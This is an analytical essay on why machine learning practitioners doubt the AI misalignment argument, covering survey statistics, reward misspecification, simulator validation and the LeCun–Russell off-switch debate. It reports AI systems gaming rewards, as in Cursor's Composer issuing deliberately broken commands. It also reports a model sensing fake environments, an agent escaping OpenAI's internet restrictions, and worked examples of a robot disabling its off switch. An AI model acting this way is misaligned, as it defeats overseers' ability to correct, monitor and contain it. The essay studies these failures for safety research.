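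Even the corrected figure measures whether respondents know a term rather than whether they understand the idea. For example, 43% of respondents had never heard of "empirical risk minimization" or had only heard of it. The term means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data, and many of them probably do this every week without using the name. Someone could likewise understand why a chess robot would avoid being unplugged without knowing the phrase "instrumental convergence". 51% of respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% agreed while barely knowing the term "instrumental convergence".

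### Nine statements and two worldviews

To find out what respondents believed, Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews with AI researchers, then turned the nine most common into statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

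| Statement, slightly shortened | Agree | Safety researchers, average | Academics, average | Industry, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients, with welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
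| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

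Field found that certain answers tended to go together, in what he described as two worldviews. People who saw "AI as a controllable tool" thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could turn them off, and that the risks were overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw "AI as an uncontrollable agent" expected self-preservation drives to emerge and wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

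These clusters group statements and don't show that respondents fall into two camps. Field connected two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. A population spread evenly from one outlook to the other could produce the same connections. Some respondents also agreed with statements from both clusters. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks are overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

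The wording also makes it harder to distinguish people who know the argument from people who don't. The statement about drives uses the word "spontaneously", but in Omohundro's argument a system reasons its way to self-preservation. A careful reader of Omohundro might therefore disagree with the statement, while someone who expects machines to wake up as they do in films might agree with it.

Safety researchers and academics differed little on that statement (3.71 versus 3.35) but greatly on whether people can always turn AI off (1.29 versus 2.93). These comparisons are rough because there were so few safety researchers, but they suggest that the main disagreement is over the correction premise. A practitioner can expect advanced systems to want to keep running and still believe that people will be able to turn them off.

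### What a correlation of −0.23 can support

People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were slightly less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated. In a sample of 86, the correlation was −0.23 (95% confidence interval about −0.42 to −0.02), on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Even if the relationship is entirely causal, differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that belief (the square of −0.23).

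Field calculated fifteen such correlations, between three safety terms and five beliefs, and marked eleven as statistically significant, including one of only −0.10. With 86 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.21 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only four or five of his do. The strongest was −0.30, between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and believing that people can always turn AI off.

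Familiarity with the alignment problem had almost no relationship with any of the five beliefs, with correlations from −0.12 to 0.04. This fits poorly with Field's explanation, because "the AI alignment problem" is the most direct name for what the skeptics supposedly haven't heard about. Only familiarity with the rarer terms correlated noticeably with the beliefs. People mostly learn those terms by reading safety researchers at length, so knowing them may reflect an existing interest in safety.

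A similar correlation appeared for a term unrelated to safety. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a kind of statistical model, were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about, with a correlation of 0.28. By Field's reasoning, worry about AGI would then stem partly from not knowing enough machine learning. The data support that conclusion no better than they support Field's.

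The safety researchers in the sample probably account for much of the pattern. They know the terms because of their job, and they are not practitioners. Field reports that only 15% of respondents who knew scalable oversight (about 3 of 20 people) thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed with the statement, because their average score was 1.29, and a single 4 would have made it higher even if the other six scores were all 1. If all seven knew the term, then 3 of the other 13 people who knew it agreed (23%), and the gap shrinks by almost a third.

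The same group could produce most of the −0.23. Suppose the seven safety researchers scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and that knowledge and belief were completely unrelated among everyone else. Field's averages put the safety researchers about 1.7 points lower on whether the risks are overstated. The standard deviation of those answers was 1.19, and for familiarity it was probably about 1.3. The correlation across the whole sample would then be

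(7/86 × 79/86 × 2 × −1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.16.

Self-selection could produce the rest of the correlation, or even all of it. Suppose Field invited 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 knew the term "instrumental convergence", and half of each group thought the risks overstated. Knowledge and doubt would then be unrelated among those invited. Suppose also that 10% of the people who didn't know the term responded, whatever they believed. Among those who did know it, 16% of the worried responded because the subject mattered to them, but only 4% of the doubters responded, having already heard the arguments. Field would get 100 responses. Only 4 of the 20 respondents who knew the term would be doubters, compared with 40 of the 80 who didn't, and the correlation would be −0.24. Field acknowledges that skeptics may have been less inclined to take part.

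Even in a random sample, doubt could cause unfamiliarity rather than the reverse. Someone who starts to worry about AI will read about it and pick up the vocabulary, while someone who concluded years ago that AGI is a century away has little reason to. Familiarity and doubt would be negatively correlated whichever one caused the other.

### The reading experiment

An experiment can separate cause from effect better than a correlation can, and Field included a small one. Respondents rated the nine statements, read a short text, and rated the statements again. The survey software chose one of four texts for each person at random:

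- an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which summarizes the alignment problem
- an excerpt from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning that is mostly about other technologies
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as the control because it mentions neither AGI nor existential risk

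After reading, respondents were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was not statistically significant and the four texts had similar effects. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing. This fits the AI Impacts results, in which many researchers endorsed his account of the problem after reading a summary. Many of Field's respondents may have already agreed with Russell, in which case his excerpt had little room to change their views.

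Field takes the result as a sign of robust worldviews, and suggests that people may have been defensive. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If individual answers tended to shift by 0.8 of a point for unrelated reasons, groups that small could reliably detect a difference between two texts only if it was at least about 0.7 of a point. Few people change their opinion of AI that much in under five minutes. The result counts against the idea that most doubters need only hear the argument once, but it doesn't show whether a course of several weeks would persuade them.

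### Which readings researchers liked

A respondent may also dislike a text for reasons unrelated to its argument. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 randomly selected authors from three leading machine learning conferences to rate eight introductions to AI safety from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

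The researchers preferred technical material by machine learning researchers. The first posts of a blog series by Jacob Steinhardt ranked highest on all three measures, followed overall by Gates's talk about the interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman addressed to language researchers. Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine* came fifth. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with deep learning came seventh, and Joe Carlsmith's lecture on power-seeking AI came last. In their written comments, they repeatedly asked for empirical evidence and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

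Gates concluded that texts popular among people already worried about AI may not work well for machine learning researchers. But a reader who commented on the study pointed out that people can like a text without being persuaded by it, and that an article that wasn't about AI risk could have won. Steinhardt's winning posts barely discuss AI risk. Carlsmith's lecture is about the incentive to seek power, which is close to the premise that practitioners in the AI Impacts survey found hardest to believe. The lecture's low rating may therefore reflect its claims more than its presentation.

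Other readers suggested that status might matter, since a researcher may call a claim "insightful" when it comes from a respected colleague and "speculative" when it comes from a stranger. One proposed showing people the same texts with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status was probably important but doubted there would be the money or access to test it. The participants also knew that Gates and Burns supported safety work, and Gates had not yet paid them. Gates thought this made little difference, because they criticized the texts freely.

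### Four other explanations

Steinhardt explains the divide differently in *More Is Different for AI* (2022), his introduction to the series that came top. He distinguishes an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, from a philosophy approach, which reasons about very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments that no current system could carry out. People strongly committed to the engineering approach tend to find the philosophy approach "confused and ungrounded", and Steinhardt estimates that the median machine learning researcher has about zero sympathy for it. In a discussion of *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, a later part of the series, he estimated that his field relies 95% on empiricism and 5% on philosophy when making predictions, and recommended a split closer to half and half.

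Distrust of thought experiments fits the results of both small studies fairly well. Engineers who distrust them would be unlikely to have read much about instrumental convergence, which would explain Field's weak correlation. Reading a five-minute excerpt would not change their standards of evidence, and they would rate the texts much as Gates and Burns found. Such engineers could understand the argument well enough to summarize it correctly and still think that this kind of reasoning has a poor record.

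Some proponents of the argument go further and blame mistaken habits of thought for doubt about it. They say researchers confuse a cautious prediction with a cautious decision. When a toll bridge is planned, caution leads its financiers to assume few cars and its engineers to assume many heavy trucks. These proponents argue that researchers who predict modest effects from AI are being cautious like the financiers, when safety requires the engineers' kind of caution. They also say researchers wait for an unmistakable warning before acting, treat AGI as one more machine learning system, and think about extinction too abstractly to feel alarmed.

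These habits would explain why researchers who assign a 10% chance to catastrophe carry on as usual. They explain less well why anyone assigns a low chance, because this account assumes the argument is strong and addresses only why people resist it. A simpler explanation for the inaction may be that many researchers have no settled probability to act on, as the inconsistent extinction estimates in the AI Impacts surveys suggest.

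Research incentives are another possible explanation for the doubt. Machine learning researchers usually build their reputations by improving scores on shared benchmarks, and there is no good benchmark for how a future superintelligence would behave. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, reports that few researchers took up alignment out of intellectual curiosity, and attributes the field's eventual interest to the usefulness of alignment methods for large language models.

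Incentives may also have caused some of the unfamiliarity. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), later wrote that he and his co-authors had written for an academic audience, much of which would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. A practitioner could have read the paper carefully and learned a lot about safety research but little about why some of the paper's authors considered it urgent. But incentives better explain why practitioners would neglect the argument than why they would disbelieve it. In Field's survey, the people in industry were the least inclined to say that safety work wastes time, although this is weak evidence because there were only 14 of them and they may have wanted to sound responsible.

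Some people understand the argument and think it is wrong. Of Field's respondents who knew instrumental convergence well, 29% believed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the others. That 29% is only about five people, but unfamiliarity can't explain their opinion. Some written comments also address particular premises. One respondent argued that intelligence and autonomy are separate and that language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another rejected a reading because it extended a trend indefinitely, and said that the same method applied to computer chips would predict impossibly small transistors. A defender of the argument could answer both objections, but it would be unfair to call either respondent uninformed.

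Studying the literature can also give critics more to question. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI. Anyone who works through such a review will know the argument better than most practitioners do, and may become more or less doubtful as a result.

All of these explanations are compatible with a correlation of −0.23. Someone might skip the alignment literature because nobody mentioned it, because it seemed too philosophical, because it would not help with their next paper, or because they had considered the capability premise and judged it false. In each case, they would know fewer of the terms and doubt the risk slightly more. Knowing the alignment problem by name made little difference, so on the present evidence, distrust of abstract argument and considered disagreement explain at least as much of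 the doubt as unfamiliarity does.

A better test would be to ask people to state the argument in their own words, then ask whether they accept it, and then teach it to a randomly chosen half. If unfamiliarity explains doubt, doubt should fall among those who learn to state the argument correctly. If engineers are mainly waiting for empirical evidence, the incidents of 2026 should have changed more minds than any reading could, including the minds of people who still don't know what instrumental convergence is.

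## An attempt by engineers to redefine the problem

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua build driver-assistance and self-driving systems at the company Mobileye. In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020), they took up the misalignment argument on their own initiative, not in response to a survey or interview. They concluded that the argument identifies a real danger in existing technology but that the usual definition of misalignment is too broad to be useful, and they proposed a narrower one.

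They wrote that AI practitioners either had not heard of the problem or did not seem to care, and they gave two explanations. The first is that the argument assumes an advanced machine intelligence, and nobody can predict whether or when one will exist. The second is that writers on alignment count every unforeseen side effect as misalignment, which would make all technology count as unsafe. They based this on their knowledge of the field, not on a survey. Doubt about timing was also common in Gates's interviews two years later. The complaint that misalignment is defined too broadly was not a common objection there, but it resembles the reply that perfect alignment isn't needed, since both object to a standard that no product could meet.

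### Driverless cars with nobody in them

The authors agreed with their colleagues that AGI was not close, but they thought the danger did not depend on it. In 2020, without any scientific advance, developers could train a fairly good product on existing data, release it to millions of people, and keep improving it by reinforcement learning on what happened in the real world.

Their main example is a fleet of driverless cars that learns from its own driving. The designers want safety, usefulness and comfort, so they use the reward

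R = c_s R_s + c_u R_u + c_c R_c

where the three c's are weights. R_s is −1 if there is an accident and 0 otherwise. R_u is minus the average amount by which the car falls short of the legal speed. R_c is minus the average jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. The authors call this reward "completely reasonable". They then imagine that all the cars suddenly stop. The confused passengers get out, the cars lock their doors, and the cars drive off along the highway at exactly the legal speed.

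An example with invented numbers shows why the empty cars score better. The weights are 10,000 for safety, 1 for each km/h below the limit, and 10 for each unit of jerk. Over some period, an ordinary taxi service has a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident, averages 20 km/h below the limit because of traffic and stops, and averages 0.5 units of jerk. The empty cars have a 1-in-50,000 chance of an accident, average 1 km/h below the limit because they stood still at the start, and average 0.02 units of jerk.

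| Policy | Safety | Usefulness | Comfort | Total | Total with a passenger term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary taxi service | −1 | −20 | −5 | −26 | 4 |
| Empty cars on the highway | −0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Full cars that never let anyone out | −0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | −1.4 | 58.6 |

The empty cars do better on every term, so no choice of positive weights could make the taxi service win, and the designers have to add a term. Suppose they add 60 times the share of time that a car has passengers aboard, which is one half for the taxi service. The taxi service now beats the empty cars, but both lose to a car that picks people up and never lets them out. The paper claims more generally that however many obvious terms the designers add, a strong enough optimizer will find a solution they did not anticipate.

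They write that no catastrophe happened because of this "bug", but they drop the quotation marks in the next sentence, where they warn that such a bug could destroy people's confidence in the service. Engineers wouldn't normally call it a bug, because the program does exactly what the reward specifies. The authors know this, since it is the point of their example. So an engineer who calls a misaligned system buggy has not necessarily missed the argument.

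Their other example is a chatbot that developers train on text from the web, release to hundreds of millions of users, and then train further to make people happy. It learns that less intelligent people tend to be happier, and its conversations slowly make society more careless. This would be harder to spot than a taxi with no passengers, and could take a generation to notice, if anyone noticed at all.

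### Defining a bad outcome

To state the problem exactly, the authors begin with an alignment verifier, a function R_a that takes a whole sequence of states of the world and returns 1 if the sequence is acceptable to people and 0 if it is catastrophic. A system's behaviour makes some sequences more likely than others. If P is the resulting probability distribution, it is δ-aligned when

P[R_a = 1] ≥ 1 − δ,

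so with δ = 0.01 at most one sequence in a hundred is catastrophic. A reward is (ε, δ)-aligned if every policy that comes within ε of the highest possible reward produces a δ-aligned distribution. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) The authors think the existing literature amounts to this definition with both numbers set to zero.

If designers could write R_a as a program, they could repair nearly any reward by adding c(R_a − 1) to it, where c is very large. This would subtract c from the reward for catastrophic sequences and leave the reward for acceptable ones unchanged. But according to the paper, people have only an intuitive notion of R_a and can't express it efficiently as a computer function, which is the specification premise.

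They object that the definition leaves out how the catastrophe comes about. Suppose the driverless cars work exactly as a good designer would want, and professional drivers then lose their jobs and riot. The verifier returns 0 for the riots, so the cars count as misaligned. By the same reasoning, the authors say, the combustion engine is misaligned because of climate change.

That criticism of the formula is fair, but the formula is their own reconstruction of the argument. The original argument concerns systems that competently pursue a goal their makers did not intend. A taxi that takes people where they want to go has no such goal, even if it harms taxi drivers. The formula is so broad because it defines misalignment by outcomes alone. Still, practitioners may well encounter "misalignment" in this broad sense, since the UCL survey team classified a general worry about high-stakes decisions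 under alignment and control.

### Strategic and agnostic misalignment

The authors propose separating two kinds of harm by when the world changes. Misalignment is strategic if the learner changes the distribution of events in the world while optimizing its reward. It is agnostic if the learner leaves the world alone while it learns and the harm follows later, through an unforeseen chain of consequences. The empty taxis are an example of strategic misalignment, since the cars learn on real roads and get a higher score by removing real passengers. The authors class binge viewing on Netflix as agnostic because the recommendation system only learned what viewers already liked, and the habit emerged after its release. In his slides for the paper, *On the Ethics of Building AI Responsibly*, Shalev-Shwartz adds that only stopping progress could prevent agnostic problems, and that the strategic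 problem is unique to AI.

The formal version relies on what the authors call a buffered environment, in practice a simulator. It gives the learner the same observations and actions as the real world but has its own, simpler states, and a function μ maps each real state to a simulated one. A learner is δ-non-strategic if it learns in a buffered environment and its final policy is δ-aligned there. The authors accept that this policy may still do harm outside the simulator, but they classify any such harm as either a butterfly effect or malicious use, "both of which are not an AI problem".

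In its informal discussion, the paper repeatedly describes strategic change as intentional, but its formal definition contains no test of intention. The definition depends only on where the learning took place and whether the results looked acceptable there.

Their first theorem is that learning from fixed data is non-strategic. Suppose a developer trains a model on pairs of inputs x and correct answers y, such as photographs and their labels. Training produces a function h, and the model's action on each input is h(x). The choice of h doesn't affect which pairs come up. The verifier checks only the pairs, so if the original collection was acceptable, it stays acceptable under every h.

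The theorem is correct, but it proves less than the word "safe" suggests. The verifier sees photographs and labels, never the model's output, so a model that answered every photograph with an insult would pass. The authors say the verifier loses nothing by looking at states without actions, which is normally true because a state can include a record of past actions. But if the states in this proof included the model's answers, different models would produce different states and the proof would fail. The theorem shows only that a learner can't alter data that somebody has already collected.

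The experiments on emergent misalignment are hard to fit into this redefinition. GPT-4o began giving hostile responses after training on a fixed set of insecure code, and it could not change the world as it learned. The engineers could reply that the insecure code was not an acceptable training set, but then a person would have to recognize from the code alone that training on it could make a model talk about taking over the world.

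### Checking a policy in a simulator

Reinforcement learning is harder to clear, because the learner's actions do change what happens next, even in a simulator. The authors' second result is a way to check the finished policy. Draw at least

m = log(1/ν)/δ

sequences at random from the policy's behaviour in the simulator and show them to a person. If the person approves every one, the policy is δ-aligned in the simulator, with confidence 1 − ν.

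For the proof, suppose the true rate of catastrophic sequences, δ′, is greater than δ. The chance that m random sequences all turn out well is (1 − δ′)^m, which is at most e^(−δ′m) and therefore less than e^(−δm). For the chosen m, e^(−δm) is at most ν. With δ = 0.01 and ν = 0.05, a person has to approve 300 sequences. If each is a ten-minute drive, that takes 50 hours. To show that fewer than one drive in a million is catastrophic, the person would need about 3 million drives, or 250 years of full-time work.

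The confidence also applies to only one policy at a time. If developers test 20 bad policies and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. They would have to lower ν to account for the number of attempts.

The result depends on several assumptions, of which the authors name only the first:

- A person who watches a simulated sequence can tell whether it is aligned.
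- The sequences are independent samples of what the policy normally does.
- The simulator is closed, so nothing the learner does inside it affects the world.
- For the result to be of use after release, the simulator must also contain whatever could go wrong in reality.

The authors call the first of these the human validator assumption and admit it may be false. In the chatbot example, the simulator doesn't track anyone's intelligence, so a person reading simulated conversations would see only happy people. The authors call this "the matrix problem", after the film in which people don't know their world is an illusion, and leave it to future work. Human judges had already been fooled on a much simpler task, by the claw Ngo and colleagues describe that appeared to be holding a ball.

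The method can still work with an imperfect validator. If a person overlooks half of all catastrophic sequences at random, 300 approvals support a limit of 2% instead of 1%. If the person overlooks nine in ten, the limit is 10%. But if the person always overlooks one kind of catastrophe, they will miss it however many samples they check, and an optimizer rewarded for human approval may produce that kind.

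Shalev-Shwartz himself has doubts about simulators. In a 2023 talk, *4 AI revolutions in AI happened in the last 4 years*, he complained that statistical evidence of a car's safety no longer applies after a software update, and asked who would validate the simulator. His own solution for driving is a set of fixed rules outside the learned policy. For example, a car can follow any policy until it gets too close to the one in front, and then the rules override the policy and make the car brake. If other drivers behave within stated limits, the car will provably not cause a collision. This guarantee is strong, but it covers only the one hazard that the engineers managed to define, so the empty taxis would satisfy it because they never hit anyone.

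### Which premises survive

The paper keeps the specification premise unchanged and bases its whole argument on it. It replaces the usual capability premise, that a machine outperforms people in most domains, with a weaker one that requires only a very strong optimizer within one domain. It cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, as proof that such optimizers exist. This makes its warning more immediate than Russell's or Bostrom's, and it answers colleagues who say that AGI is too far off to discuss.

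The authors don't discuss orthogonality. A reinforcement learner in their model maximizes whatever reward it gets, so the question of whether intelligence brings good values can't arise. They mention instrumental convergence only in passing, though the locked doors are a small example of it. They explain that the cars lock their doors because passengers would otherwise disrupt the cars' plan.

They fully accept the correction premise for a very advanced system, and Shalev-Shwartz's slides describe the problem of a reliable stop button as "unsolvable for AGI". But for a narrow system trained in a simulator, they think testing can work wherever the human validator assumption holds. They call reinforcement learning in the real world categorically unsafe, because even generating the test sequences could be dangerous.

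The engineers' definition does not cover goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. *CoinRun* (2023) formalizes this with an intended reward R and another reward R′. The agent acts as if it were maximizing R′ everywhere, but this also maximizes R only in the training environments. If the training environments are a simulator and the new ones are the real world, a person could watch 300 simulated runs, see the agent collect the coin in every one, and correctly approve them all. The learner is then non-strategic by the engineers' definition. When it competently pursues the wrong goal after release, their scheme has to class the result as a butterfly effect or malicious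 use, although it is neither.

This failure differs from the matrix problem because the person judges every sequence correctly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an experiment in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. During training, both its visits and the feedback were correct. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always went in the wrong order, and the agent skilfully followed that one. More varied simulations would catch some of these cases, but only if somebody thinks of the variation that matters. The 2021 paper presented its demonstrations as the first of their kind, so the three engineers could not have known of them in 2020. Their definition still excludes one of the two main ways a trained network can acquire a wrong goal.

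### A recommender that changes its users

The other weak point is the boundary between learning from data and learning from experience. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines the kind of system that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered harmless, a recommender that predicts what people will click. Besides learning to predict its users better, the recommender can become more accurate by making them easier to predict, either by changing their interests or by driving the unpredictable ones away. Either would be an auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs.

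Krueger and colleagues do not treat all such change as bad. A collision alarm that works well also changes its own data, because it reduces collisions. They say an incentive to take an unwanted shortcut can be present, revealed, or pursued. It is present if the shortcut would improve the score. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the shortcut at better than chance rates. It is pursued if the learner takes the shortcut. A hidden incentive is present but not revealed, and developers may be relying on it to stay hidden without knowing it exists.

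They tested this with a problem simple enough to calculate by hand. A learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. If the variance of that other number is 1, the false prediction adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and reduces it by 1 at the next step. Ordinary training rarely found this trick, because it adjusts the learner only to reduce the present error. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often began to make the false prediction, even though the measure of success was the same.

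In another test, an agent played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. The researchers set the agent to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should never have cooperated. When trained by Q-learning, a standard method, without an outer loop, it still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

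They also built a toy news recommender, in which showing people an article increased their interest in the topic and affected whether they came back. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only once accuracy passed 60%, so it could not be seen in weaker learners. Because the researchers had built drift into the simulation, the experiment shows only that a change of training method can amplify it. As a remedy, they rotated the learners among separate copies of the environment so that none would benefit from the changes it made. This worked in the two small tests but not for the recommender.

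Both papers are about learners that benefit from changing the world, but Krueger and colleagues locate the problem more precisely. The first theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues requires a fixed collection of data. A company that retrains its recommender every night on the previous day's clicks doesn't have one, even if each night's training is ordinary supervised learning. So the Netflix example is probably misclassified, or at least can't be classified without knowing how often the company retrains the system and how it chooses between versions.

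### Language models trained with tools

In 2020, the three engineers used BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, as an example of learning from data. By 2023, large language models had changed the field, but Shalev-Shwartz still listed learning from data as safe in his talk. That category covers pretraining but not the reinforcement learning that developers now apply afterwards, in environments where the model runs programs, edits files and uses other tools. The engineers had warned about this order, in which a good product is first built from data and then learns from experience. Whether the experience is buffered varies by company and training run.

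The coding company Cursor has come closest to the dangerous version. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns customers' reactions to its Composer model into rewards and releases a retrained version as often as every five hours. Cursor trains on real use because a simulator can imitate a computer much better than it can imitate the person using it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty, writing that a conversational AI trained in a simulator could be no better than the simulator.

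Composer's behavior resembled that in the story of the empty taxis. Cursor penalized it for bad edits but not for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Without intervention, its rate of editing would have fallen steeply. It also learned to issue a deliberately broken command when it was likely to fail a task, because Cursor was discarding examples with broken commands from the training data. The engineers noticed both habits and changed the training. They write that each attempted reward hack "essentially becomes a bug report", and argue that customers with work to do are harder to fool than a benchmark.

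This is decent evidence against the word "categorically". Cursor trained a model on live users, the model found loopholes, and people caught them. But the customers could see that their code wasn't being written. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want". The chatbot that makes people happy could meet that condition and still do great harm, and its users would have no reason to complain because they would be getting what they want.

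Most companies still do most of this training in simulated environments, and it is unclear whether anyone can validate them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by that spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of its environments for faults, including some that a model could exploit. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings. These reviewers were judging environments rather than sequences of behaviour, but they were specialists looking for known kinds of fault, which should be easier than recognizing any outcome that people would regret.

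Developers have also begun to automate the validator's job. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated detectors that monitor a model as it works and pass suspicious activity to other automated systems, which alert staff if they find a likely violation. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. The theorem would still apply as long as the automated validator recognizes every catastrophe, and the same arithmetic applies if it misses some. The assumption that the policy behaves normally during the check has also weakened. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment.

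The requirement that the simulator be closed has become a practical concern since 2020, when it looked like a technicality. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Barring access brings OpenAI's practice closer to the buffered environment and should reduce the harm an agent can do while it is learning, but an agent could still learn a wrong goal there and pursue it after release.

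## The public dispute over survival drives and the off switch

Yann LeCun is probably the best-known AI practitioner to reject the misalignment argument. In 2019, when he was chief AI scientist at Facebook, he debated it in public with Stuart Russell, who had done much to develop it. LeCun wrote several long replies, and they show in more detail than any survey answer which parts of the argument he accepts.

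### Where a survival drive would come from

The dispute began on 26 September 2019, when Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator* by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolution. Natural selection gave even the simplest animals an instinct to survive. In their view, AI systems have no such instinct because they never went through natural selection, and intelligence alone will not produce one.

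Zador and LeCun concluded from the behavior of other intelligent animals that the drive for dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates.

The article accepts more of the misalignment argument than its title suggests. It says intelligence provides the means to reach a goal but not the goal itself, which is close to the orthogonality premise. Bostrom inferred from this that a machine might pursue almost any goal, while Zador and LeCun inferred that it would pursue whatever goal we set for it. Zador and LeCun's conclusion follows only if we can set the goal correctly.

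The article is about machines like HAL and Skynet, which turn on people to save themselves. It does not mention instrumental convergence, so someone who read only this article would not learn that a machine might protect itself merely to finish a job.

### The coffee robot

A commenter named Elliot Olds raised that possibility when LeCun posted the article on Facebook. Olds wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down because it would then make less. Russell followed with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. He argued that if a person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables that person, its best plan includes pressing the button, even without hatred or a survival instinct. His comment appears in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador,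 and More*, a lightly edited copy of the thread.

LeCun answered that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine but foolish enough to give it an objective without safeguards.

Russell's reasoning is easy to check with invented numbers, using a milder version in which the robot disables its own switch instead of disabling the person. Delivering the coffee is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. If the robot leaves the switch alone, there is a 20% chance that someone turns it off first, so its expected score is 0.8. Disabling the switch removes that risk but takes time and effort, which lower the score by 0.05 to 0.95. The robot therefore disables the switch, and would do so for any deduction below 0.2.

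Zador objected that killing people would be a poor plan for any robot that was not all-powerful, because people would retaliate. In the example, retaliation lowers the robot's chance of success. If an attempt to disable the switch works only half the time, and people shut the robot down whenever it fails, the attempt is worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, and the robot should leave the switch alone. Russell replied, fairly, that Zador had changed the problem. But Zador's objection shows that other considerations can outweigh a reason to resist shutdown. The objection is strongest for weak machines, since a robot whose attempts succeed 95% of the time would score 0.9 by trying.

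LeCun first replied that the robot has no further reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is true for a single cup. If the robot's job is to bring one cup on each of 250 working days, a 20% chance of permanent shutdown on the first morning means 50 fewer cups on average. Giving machines short, limited tasks would considerably reduce the incentive to avoid shutdown, but many of the tasks people want done are long and open-ended.

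### Safeguards and loopholes

LeCun's main remedy was to add "safeguard terms" to the objective. He compared leaving them out to building a car without brakes. In the example, the designers could subtract 0.5 whenever the robot disables its switch. Disabling it would then be worth only 0.45, so the robot would leave the switch alone.

Now suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door, which keeps people away from the switch. Locking it lowers the robot's reward by 0.1 but does not trigger the penalty.

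| Robot's choice | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Disable the switch | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Lock the kitchen door | 0.90 | 0.90 |

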